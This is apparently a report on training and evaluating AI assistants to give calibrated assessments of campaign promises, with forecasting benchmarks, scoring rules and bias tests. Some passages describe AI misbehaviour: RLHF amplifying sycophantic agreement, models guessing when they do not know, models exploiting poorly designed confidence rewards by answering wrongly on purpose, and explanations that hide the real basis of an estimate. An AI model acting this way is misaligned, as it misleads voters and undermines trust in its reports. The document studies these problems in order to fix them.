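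OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to elicit a particular response, and that the experiment didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often such lists appear, but a voter could easily write "I'm in a hurry." Anthropic objected that IFPG had collected some of its answers through an API, the connection that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that an internal comparison had found Claude's API answers similar to those on the website. Anthropic's objection also applies to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, which used APIs for every model except Meta's.

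Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and that Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic said requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a week in September. As with OpenAI's figure for biased responses, a tiny share can still involve many people.

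Other tests gave different error rates because they used different questions and different ways of counting errors. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *AI and Elections*, by States United, a group that works on election rules, found that accuracy had improved but that answers were often incomplete and directed voters to the official state website less than half the time.

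Facts about promises are probably harder to get right than facts about voting. A state publishes its registration deadline on one official page, but finding out whether councils have hired inspectors may mean checking hundreds of budgets. An assessment also depends on several facts. If it depends on six, each has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

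### Forecasting

Models are quickly catching up with human forecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares them on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so models can't rely on memory. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. In a Metaculus tournament in the summer of 2025, a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants, most of them human.

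In November 2026, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) cited the institute's newer work to support the statement that AI has been doing better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey from August, reports only that systems that search for information and reason about it have approached human accuracy on selected sets of questions, but it covers years of research, much of it on weaker models. The survey also finds no good evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting software. For a promise such as building 1.5 million homes, an assistant should therefore take the trend from official forecasts or a statistical program and use its own judgement only to assess what might change that trend.

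These results may not carry over fully to campaign promises. Most of the questions that researchers have been able to score were settled within weeks or months, while a government has four or five years to keep a promise. People who write forecasting questions also define exactly what counts as "yes", which politicians often don't. And models can use other people's forecasts for big events, but not for whether a council will hire housing inspectors, because nobody is betting on that. According to Bot Mutiny, all the platforms in IFPG's study commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi when asked who was winning a race.

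Vivalt provides separate evidence on the last stage of a promise, its effect. She had AI forecast 3,068 results from 39 economics papers. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than assuming that a policy has no effect, or that its effect equals the average found in other papers. This is impressive because in her earlier work on development programmes, one study's results predicted another's badly. Vivalt also suggests that fuller descriptions of a study may improve the forecasts, so an assistant would probably do better with a detailed plan than with a slogan. But economics papers usually report what happened to people who were offered a programme. Judging a promise is harder, because the assistant must also forecast whether a government will get the programme running.

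*No Note Is an Island* (2026) has a design that researchers could adapt for promises. Models predict how rule changes to Weibo Annotations, a Chinese system in which users fact-check posts, altered activity there. The paper estimates what would have happened without each change and counts a difference of more than 20% as an increase or a decrease, so it measures the policy's effect rather than whatever happened afterwards. Twelve people who knew the system answered the same 40 questions with the same information as the models, which makes the comparison fair. But a version for promises would need many more policies, since all 40 questions came from five rule changes. Answering "increase" every time would have got 16 of them right.

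### Admitting ignorance

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models for specific facts and, for the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

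The rate strongly affects how far a voter can trust a model's answers, though it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer correctly. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24 questions, and declines the rest, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The other gives wrong answers to 4% of them, or one or two questions, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong.

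Attia and Chudziak's results show the benefit of admitting ignorance. They told all seven models to answer "unknown" if they weren't confident. Claude Sonnet declined to place a party 54% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never declined. If declining counts as a failure, Claude appears to be one of the weaker models, with 21% correct overall. But when it did give an answer, it was right 15 times out of 33, or 45%, compared with 26% for Gemini. These numbers are small, and the models are from an older generation. Google's newer models guess least in Artificial Analysis's test, so a company's record with one generation is a poor guide to the next.

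Asking several models may also reveal some uncertainty that a single model's answer doesn't show. Corti and Siraj found that their three models tended to disagree more about parties for which the models' average was further from the experts' view. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.43, partly because GPT-4o treated only 4% of sentences as relevant while the other two treated about a quarter as relevant. Disagreement is a reason to look more closely at a promise, though models that agree may still be wrong.

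### The weakest link

Of the skills needed to judge promises, AI models are probably weakest at recognising when the evidence is too poor to support a confident answer. They also get current facts wrong, and Claude's error rate of one in three on voting procedures is worse than any average in Peters and colleagues. But ChatGPT's rate was one in ten, which suggests that developers can reduce such errors with better search. Voters can also check a deadline by following a link, but they can't easily notice that an assistant has left out a warning.

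Campaign promises also tend to come with the kinds of evidence that the models handled worst. Politicians often word their pledges vaguely, and the candidate's figures usually contradict the opponents'. Labour, for example, promised to train "thousands more" midwives without giving a baseline. The promise might be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on the starting point. An assistant that picks a starting point without telling the voter could look up every fact correctly and forecast very well, yet still give an estimate for a different promise. Developers' tests for political bias wouldn't catch this, because the assistant could make the same mistake for every party.

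Models may be even worse at forecasting four years ahead, but there is too little evidence to tell. For now, developers could do more about the problem that researchers have measured, by having an assistant state its reading of the pledge and list what it couldn't find before it gives a number. GPT-5.4 declined every time it had no relevant passage, so models can learn to stop when evidence is missing. Vague and conflicting evidence is harder to handle because the model always has something to quote.

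## How could a model be trained to give calibrated assessments?

A developer could show a model thousands of old campaign pledges, ask for the probability that each was kept, and reward it for probabilities close to the actual outcomes. Researchers have tested this method on news questions whose answers are known within weeks or months, and it makes models better calibrated. Nobody seems to have tried it on campaign pledges, so the training set described below is a proposal.

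### Why human approval isn't enough

Developers already train assistants on human approval, using a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well for qualities people can see, such as clarity. But someone comparing two answers about the insulation law today can't know how many homes landlords will have insulated in four years, so they can only pick the answer that sounds better.

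An answer may sound better because it agrees with the person asking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can amplify a preference for agreement. In the standard theory, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is how strongly the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a voter is sure that the plan will cut bills, and the model would originally agree 40% of the time. If agreeing earns one more point than disagreeing and β is 1, the share of answers that agree rises to:

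0.4e ÷ (0.4e + 0.6) ≈ 0.64

If β is 2, it rises to 83%. But if the model originally agreed 1% of the time, a β of 1 raises that to just 3%. The danger is greatest when a model could easily have answered either way, as it often could about a promise. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. That is harder for promises, because their method deals with false beliefs, and nobody knows yet whether the voter is wrong about the insulation law.

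People also mark answers down for expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, while statements with hedges such as "I think" averaged −1.86. The human raters also disliked hedging, though they didn't particularly favor emphatic certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence. These models are old, but a developer who relied on such ratings today would risk teaching an assistant to leave out "probably" when a promise is uncertain.

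If supporters of both parties rate the answers, they might also reward those that give each plan the same praise and criticism, since such answers may offend the fewest people. This is only a guess, whereas the evidence that raters reward agreement and confidence is fairly strong.

### A score that rewards honesty

Once the outcome is in, a developer can score a forecast without asking anyone's opinion. Suppose that, on the evidence available, a promise has a chance p of succeeding, and the model says q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the promise succeeds and q² if it fails, so the expected loss is:

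L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

The slope of this curve is 2q − 2p. It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is smallest at q = p. A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

A model can be trained to give calibrated probabilities with the logarithmic score, which gives a reward of ln q if the promise succeeds and ln(1 − q) if it fails, where q is the model's stated probability of success. This score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a promise succeeds after the model gave it a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty barely changes, but the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. Rewarding the model only for being on the right side of 50% would not train calibration,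 because 51% and 99% would earn the same reward when the promise succeeded.

### Training on questions with known answers

Reinforcement learning means adjusting a model so that it does more of whatever earned a high reward. For forecasting, it usually goes like this:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, and a date before that answer came out.
2. Give the model only articles published by that date.
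3. Have it write out its reasoning and a probability several times.
4. Score each probability against the outcome.
5. Adjust the model so that reasoning that scored above the group's average becomes more likely.
6. Repeat with thousands of other questions.

Suppose the model makes four separate estimates of the chance that a promise will succeed, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and the promise failed. The Brier penalties are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, averaging 0.175. Training then makes the reasoning behind the 10% estimate more likely and the reasoning behind the 70% estimate much less likely. A single outcome always favours the most extreme estimate in the right direction, so the model can learn calibration only from many promises, including the occasional one that succeeds against the odds.

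Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then added about ten times as many computer-generated ones. The model saw each question once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the answers. These are the results on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
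|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training, combining seven answers | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Training made the model more accurate than o1, which was probably far larger, but the market was still much more accurate than both.

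The usual algorithm divides each answer's advantage, meaning how far it scored above or below the group's average, by the spread of scores in the group. When this division was removed, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39% to 8%.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a promise has a 10% chance of success, and the model says 5% half the time and 15% the other half. These are the advantages before any division:

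| | Promise fails (90% of the time) | Promise succeeds (10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Saying 5% | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Saying 15% | −0.01 | +0.09 |

Over many such promises, the pushes cancel out because 0.9 × 0.01 equals 0.1 × 0.09, so the model's average answer stays at 10%. Dividing by the spread turns every figure into +1 or −1. Nine updates in ten then push the model towards 5%, and the tenth pushes back with only the same force as each of the others, so the model becomes overconfident. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version of this result in *AlphaBet*. In their experiments, too, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the model's top answer was right.

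### Confidence in facts

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score for questions that already have a right answer. Their model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. It earns one point for being right, minus the Brier penalty on its confidence. A model might seem able to cheat by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence, which would carry no penalty. But a calibrated answer with a chance p of being right earns, on average:

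p − p(1 − p) = p²

The most likely answer therefore always earns the highest expected reward. This isn't true of every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, a model can gain by deliberately answering wrongly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can exploit badly designed confidence rewards in practice, and gives conditions that prevent this.

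Damani and colleagues trained their model on questions that require facts from several passages, some of which they removed. Training on correctness alone left a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward cut it to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62% against 63%). This is promising for judging pledges, because current models are weak at recognising when evidence is missing. On unfamiliar kinds of question, though, the error was 0.21, which was still less than half the error from training on correctness alone. A voter couldn't rely on confidence figures that were typically about 20 points off, so a developer who wants calibrated answers about pledges should train the model on them.

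### Larger training sets and better rewards

Prediction markets don't have enough questions for large-scale training, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated questions from news articles. One model wrote questions based on about 248,000 articles, and another discarded bad questions and removed clues to the answers, which left about 52,000 questions. More than 40% of the questions selected during this process had contained the answer. Training on questions that still had these clues made the trained model worse at forecasting.

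The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, it got a better Brier score than an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Many of the questions asked for a name, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence received very little reward. Adding a separate reward for the right answer cut this to 4%. An assistant trained only on the Brier score could also answer "Unknown" to open questions about a pledge, such as what is most likely to delay it.

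The method also seems to improve larger models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions. On questions from Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it beat a model seven times its size. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells tools for generating such questions.

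Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic, a forecasting start-up, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions. With Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison. Always answering 50% would score 0 on this scale, and perfect foresight would score 100. Without the tools, the model gained only three points. An assistant trained to judge pledges would probably also learn more if it had good documents to work from.

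Using a proper scoring rule seems to matter more than which proper rule is used. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five scoring rules. Training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.186 before training), and training with the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error (0.043, compared with 0.110 before training). The main comparison used only one training run for each rule, so small differences may be due to chance.

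More research doesn't always improve a model's forecasts, even after training. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked how one trained model's estimates changed as it gathered evidence on 229 questions. The model's average confidence rose from 70% to 75%, while its Brier score got slightly worse.

### A training set of past pledges

Political scientists have already done much of the work that a pledge training set would need, since Thomson and colleagues recorded what became of more than 20,000 pledges. A developer would have to add the evidence that was available at the time and a separate label for each stage. An entry for the insulation law, with invented outcomes, might look like this:

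| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Pledge | The manifesto's exact wording on election day |
| Condition | The party takes office |
| Evidence | Budgets, costings, polls and news published by election day |
| Enactment | Yes: parliament passed the law within a year |
| Delivery | No: landlords had insulated a third of the homes after four years |
| Effect | No: bills fell 4% further than in similar homes the law didn't cover |

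If the entry were labelled only "broken", training would penalise a model for correctly expecting the law to pass. With separate labels, the model can give a probability for each stage, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the developer can score only the stages the promise reached. If parliament rejects a bill, for example, the developer would score the model's forecast of enactment but not its forecast of delivery.

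Few policies get a careful evaluation, so labels for policies' effects would be scarce. The model could get extra practice at predicting effects from published economics studies, like those Vivalt used to test AI forecasts.

Manifestos have a big advantage over news as a source of questions because parties write them before anyone knows the outcome. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions based on them can give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Manifesto questions largely avoid this problem if the training set includes every testable pledge and not only the famous ones.

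The set should cover many countries, parties of the left and right, and both coalitions and single-party governments. It would still lack parties that have never held office, because they have no record of keeping or breaking pledges in government. The model should be less certain about them.

A developer could also turn each pledge into several training questions by asking about it on election day, a year later and two years later. This would also prepare the model for voters who ask halfway through a term. Ye and colleagues had their model forecast the same events on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts. The model scored 0.626 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, compared with 0.668 when it trained on one date per event.

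### When the model already knows the outcome

Old pledges are useful for training and testing only if the model doesn't know how they turned out. If it remembers that the Conservatives kept their 2019 promise of a million homes, training will reward memory instead of judgement, a problem researchers call leakage.

The usual remedy is to train only on events that happened after the model's release. Ye and colleagues did this with a model from July 2025 and events from the following months. But the 2019 pledges took until 2024 to resolve, and language models from 2019 were far too weak for this task. Relying on a model's official cutoff date, after which it supposedly has no training data, isn't safe either. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that took place that November, once they told it that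 its cutoff was later. (It may have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed the plan.)

Removing the party's name and the date wouldn't help much, since a model could still recognise a promise of a million homes. Without giving the model any documents, a developer could ask it what became of each pledge and discard the pledges it remembers. But *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a model doesn't necessarily guess at random when it hasn't seen the outcome. For example, a model that always said British governments keep their pledges would often be right without remembering anything.

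*Reading or Remembering?* also notes that researchers have built models trained only on text from before a fixed date. A model that had read nothing written after 2019 could forecast whether the promises in that year's manifestos would be kept without having already read about the outcomes. It would have less text to learn from than a current model, so what works for it might not work for the assistants voters use.

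The documents can leak the outcome too. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes this from leakage through the model itself, which cleaning the documents cannot fix. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but websites update old pages, and today's ranking reflects what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic. They suggest searching a fixed archive with reliable dates, using simple keyword matching or older search models. For pledges, the archive should include a copy of the manifesto saved before the vote, because parties can edit or delete their web pages.

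Even the choice of pledges can reveal the answer. Suppose that in 2026 a developer collects every pledge with a known outcome, and one of them is a promise to close all coal plants by 2035. If the pledge were still pending, it wouldn't be in the set, so a model could work out that the government had closed the plants early or formally given up. Paleka and colleagues found similar giveaways in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another. Their rule is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

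Finally, training can teach a model about events that came after the pledges it forecasts. If it trains on a pledge that failed because of the pandemic, it can use what it learned to forecast other pledges from 2019. Training on the pledges in date order would help, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this teaches a model to forecast only over short periods.

A more practical approach may be to train on the early steps of current pledges. A question such as "Will the government introduce the insulation bill by June?" can be settled within months, and no model has seen the answer yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on live questions and rewards it once the answers arrive. The drawback is that early steps mostly concern attempt and enactment, so a model could become very good at predicting votes in parliament without learning to estimate how long it takes to insulate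 a house.

### Slow and noisy outcomes

Nearly all the evidence that this training works comes from short-term questions. The comparison of five scoring rules used questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, which is encouraging, but those periods are still far shorter than a term in office. Chandak and colleagues tested predictions up to 2028, but only for logical consistency, and consistent predictions can all be wrong. The reported gains also differ, since on one measure the paper reports a 44% improvement and *OpenForecaster*, a blog post about the project, reports 15%.

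Labels for pledges are also less reliable than election results. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, in both directions. A promise with a true 95% chance of success then gets the label "kept" this often:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

If about a tenth of near-certain promises were wrongly labelled as broken, the model would do best by giving them about a 90% chance of being kept, so it would learn to be too cautious about them. Several people could label each promise independently, and the developer could leave out those on which they disagreed. But that would remove the most ambiguous promises, which are often the ones voters ask about.

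If the developer codes "partly kept" as 0.5, the model will learn to assign 50% both to a promise certain to end in a compromise and to one equally likely to be fully kept or fully broken. Voters would want to know the difference, so it would be better to ask the model about several thresholds, such as whether landlords will insulate at least 30%, 60% or 95% of homes, and score its probability for each.

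Pledges by the same government also tend to succeed or fail together. A recession or the collapse of a coalition can sink dozens at once, so 200 pledges contain much less information than 200 unrelated events. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of pledges and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 pledges provide about as much information as ten independent ones. A training set of 20,000 pledges may therefore provide much less information than its size suggests, and most of that information comes from covering many governments.

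If a developer assigns pledges to training and testing at random, the model can learn from the training pledges that a government collapsed, and use that to predict the outcomes of the same government's test pledges. The developer should instead reserve all the pledges from some governments for testing. The test should cover several governments, because a model could score well on a single one if it happened to predict one recession correctly.

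### Party as a shortcut

A model may learn to rely on a party's name instead of the reasons its promises succeed or fail. For example, a model trained on the poor record of Austria's Freedom Party in coalition could lower its estimate that a pledge will be kept whenever the party's name appeared, even if the party later had a large majority and experienced ministers. This shortcut would improve the model's training scores because most parties in the data have governed only a few times, so the name is a good clue to which government made the pledge.

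Training can also introduce an unintended political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, and the resulting models tended to lean left. A developer therefore can't assume that training on factual data will produce a politically neutral model. These models weren't forecasting anything, though, so the study doesn't show which way a model that assesses pledges would lean.

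One possible remedy is to train on party-swapped pairs. As in a party-swap test, the developer writes two versions of a pledge that differ only in the party's name, and states the relevant facts, such as expected seats, in both. The model gives a probability for each version, q₁ and q₂. The developer scores the real version against the outcome and adds a penalty for any gap between the two:

loss = (q₁ − o)² + λ(q₁ − q₂)²

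Here o is 1 if the promise succeeded and 0 if it failed, and λ sets how much the gap matters. Only the real version has an outcome, because nobody knows what would have happened if the other party had made the promise. The penalty should discourage the model from using the name but still let it use the facts. But if the name carries information that the description leaves out, such as a party's habit of abandoning its housing plans, the penalty will make the forecasts slightly less accurate. The developer should then add the missing fact to both versions. Nobody seems to have tested such pairs on political promises, and a model might still recognise a party from its policies or writing style.

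Forcing the model to give both parties the same average score would be a mistake. If a model is calibrated for each party, its average forecast for a party must equal the share of that party's promises that succeed. Suppose 70% of one party's promises succeed and 50% of the other's do. A model that averages 60% for both is too pessimistic about one party and too optimistic about the other. The model would learn the same error if developers deleted some of the more successful party's kept promises from the training data to make both parties appear equally reliable.

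### Tone from traits, probabilities from outcomes

Training a model on outcomes can teach it which probability to give, but not how to talk to a voter. A model trained only on the Brier score could answer "9%" and stop, or follow its estimate with advice on how to vote. Developers can use character training to address this. Anthropic has done so since early 2024, rewarding Claude for answers that come closer to a written list of traits. These include discussing political topics "as objectively and fairly as possible" and informing people without pushing them to change their views.

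For assessments of campaign promises, suitable traits might include stating how the assistant interpreted the pledge, listing what it couldn't find, using the same words for the same probabilities, and leaving the choice of party to the voter. A grader model can check all of these immediately, without waiting four years to see whether the politician keeps the promise.

Some traits could distort the estimates, though. Anthropic's list includes answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". That is sensible for a conversation about abortion. But if the evidence strongly favours one party's housing plan, a model could satisfy the trait by moving both parties' estimates towards the middle. Suppose the grader's mild preference for balance adds a penalty of λ(q − 0.5)² to the Brier penalty. The model then does best by saying:

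q = (p + 0.5λ) ÷ (1 + λ)

If the true chance is 10% and λ is 0.25, the best answer is 18%. The voter would hear that the promise is almost twice as likely to succeed as it really is.

The developer can avoid this by hiding the probabilities from the grader that scores the traits. The developer would also have to hide phrases such as "very unlikely", which reveal the approximate probability. Ye and colleagues use a simple version of this separation, with one reward for the model's forecast and another for putting it in the right format. They prove that the format reward doesn't change the best forecast as long as the model can earn that reward in full without altering its probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works with political traits.

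Neither reward ensures that the model's explanation gives the actual reasons for its estimate. In most of these experiments, the developer scores only the final number, so a model can reach a good probability through reasoning that would mislead a voter. Suppose the assistant gives the insulation law a 10% chance and blames a shortage of installers, when its estimate depends on the lack of inspectors. A developer could test for this by changing one fact at a time. If the assistant reads that councils have hired enough inspectors and its estimate rises to 40%, its explanation should have mentioned inspectors.

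## How can the assessments be checked against what happens later?

The most direct check is to record an assistant's estimates before an election and compare them with what the winner does. An outside group could do this with a public register of forecasts that nobody can change afterwards. This would also avoid a problem that spoils many tests on old pledges, which is that the assistant may have learned the outcomes in training. The test is slow, though, and it detects overconfidence much better than party bias.

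### Keeping a register

Before an election, the organisers would choose the promises, ask every assistant the same question about each one, and publish the dated answers. They should use every testable pledge in the main manifestos, or a random sample, because anyone who picks promises by hand can make an assistant look good or bad. The full list would be long but manageable. Full Fact read Labour's 2024 manifesto line by line and found nearly 300 pledges that seemed measurable.

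An entry for the insulation law might look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pledge | The manifesto's exact wording, with a saved copy of the page |
| Assistant | Model version, instructions, search settings and the pages it read |
| Recorded | 21 days before the vote, as the average of 20 separate answers |
| Condition | The party leads the government within 90 days of the vote; otherwise the entry is void |
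| Enactment: 90% | Within a year of taking office, the government passes a law requiring landlords to insulate every rented home within four years |
| Full delivery, if enacted: 10% | Four years after the law takes effect, the official housing survey shows at least 95% of rented homes meeting the standard |
| Partial delivery, if enacted: 35% | By the same date, landlords have insulated at least 60% of the homes that needed it |
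| Effect, if landlords insulate at least 30% of those homes: 15% | Heating bills in the newly insulated homes are at least 20% lower than they would have been, judged against similar owner-occupied homes |
| If the survey stops | The judges use a second source named in the entry |
| If the government weakens the law | Judges apply the original targets |
| If there is an early election | The deadlines stay the same |

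The forecast of the law's effect doesn't depend on full delivery, because a forecast that did would be void about nine times in ten. The rule about a weakened law follows Full Fact, which rates an altered pledge as "Not kept" and, where appropriate, tracks the new version separately. It gives that rating even if a war or pandemic forced the change. This is right for scoring forecasts, though it may seem harsh on a government, because the assistant's 10% chance of full delivery should already allow for such events.

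Naming a second source is worthwhile because data from the first may be unavailable. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions with detailed criteria, then settled them several months later. An expert who checked 100 of the questions by hand found three that nobody could settle properly, all because the data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted data collection.

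Vague pledges are harder to check. Full Fact's *Our new Government Tracker is live* reports that, when the tracker launched, the government had not explained how it would measure several of its promises, including the highest sustained economic growth in the G7 and greater confidence in the police. If most voters would have understood a pledge in one clear way, Full Fact judges it on that meaning, whatever the government says later. The organisers of a register could use the same rule, but they would have to apply it before asking the assistants for their assessments. They should also publish how many of each party's pledges they left out as untestable.

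Only two of Full Fact's seven ratings, "Achieved" and "Not kept", are outcomes. "Appears on track" is a forecast, so scoring an assistant against it would only compare one forecast with another.

The organisers should fix the scoring dates in advance, for example one, two and five years after the election. On each date they should score only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. A government can keep a four-year promise in its first year, but usually nobody can be sure it has broken one until the fourth. Suppose a party will eventually keep 60 of 100 promises, 20 of them in the first year. If the organisers scored every promise settled by the end of that year, they would have 20 successes and hardly any failures, and a well-calibrated assistant would look far too pessimistic.

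### Reading the results

A calibration table groups the forecasts and compares each group with what happened. Suppose 100 forecasts have reached their deadlines:

| Assistant's forecast | Promises | Succeeded | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The assistant seems overconfident, since its low forecast was too low and its high ones were too high. But results from small groups vary a lot by luck. If each promise in the last group had a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, 32 or fewer would succeed about 4% of the time, so overconfidence is likely but not proven.

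The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.212. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the share that succeeded. Each group counts in proportion to its size:

0.2 × (0.2 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.55)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.007

Resolution measures how well the assistant separated promises that succeeded from those that failed. It uses the squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate, here 60%:

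0.2 × (0.3 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.035

Uncertainty depends only on the share of promises that were kept. It is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24, which is the score someone would get by saying 60% every time. The total score is 0.007 − 0.035 + 0.24 = 0.212.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the first two parts are differences between scores. If the assistant had said 30%, 55% and 80%, matching what happened in each group, it would have scored 0.205. Its actual score was 0.007 worse because its figures were off. The corrected forecasts beat the constant 60% by 0.035, which is the resolution. So this assistant's main weakness is that it poorly distinguishes promises that will be kept from those that won't, and adjusting its confidence would barely help.

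Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would show some calibration error in a small sample. With these groups, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.005 on average, so 0.007 is little cause for concern. Chance also makes the groups look more different than they are. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split therefore overstates how well a forecaster could do after recalibration. Using many narrow groups makes this overstatement worse.

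Comparing the assistant with a constant forecast of 60% is also slightly unfair, because nobody knew before the election that 60% would succeed. The organisers should name a benchmark in advance, such as the published rate for similar governments. If that rate was 70%, the benchmark would score 0.24 + (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.25, and the assistant would have to score lower than that to add anything to a table of base rates.

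Bosse and colleagues' results show why the split is useful. On their questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a better overall score than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.149 against 0.155). GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated (0.015 against 0.018), but GPT-5's better resolution (0.076 against 0.067) more than made up for this. All five model combinations also overestimated how likely events were. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Those models date from 2025, but a similar bias today would make an assistant overestimate the chance that politicians of any party will keep their promises.

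### Testing for partisan error

An evaluator can look for a partisan lean by subtracting each outcome (1 if the promise succeeds, 0 if it fails) from its forecast and averaging the results for each party to get a signed error. If an assistant gives one party's promises an average chance of 60% and half of them succeed, the signed error is +10 points, so the assistant was too generous. If it gives the other party's promises an average chance of 50% and half succeed, the error is zero. A difference between the two errors may indicate bias.

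Detecting a ten-point gap takes a lot of promises. The usual formula for the number needed from each party is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 390

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The 0.25 is the variance of an outcome with a 50% chance. If the assistant could correctly sort promises into those with a 10% chance and those with a 90% chance, the variance would fall to 0.09, and about 140 promises per party would be enough.

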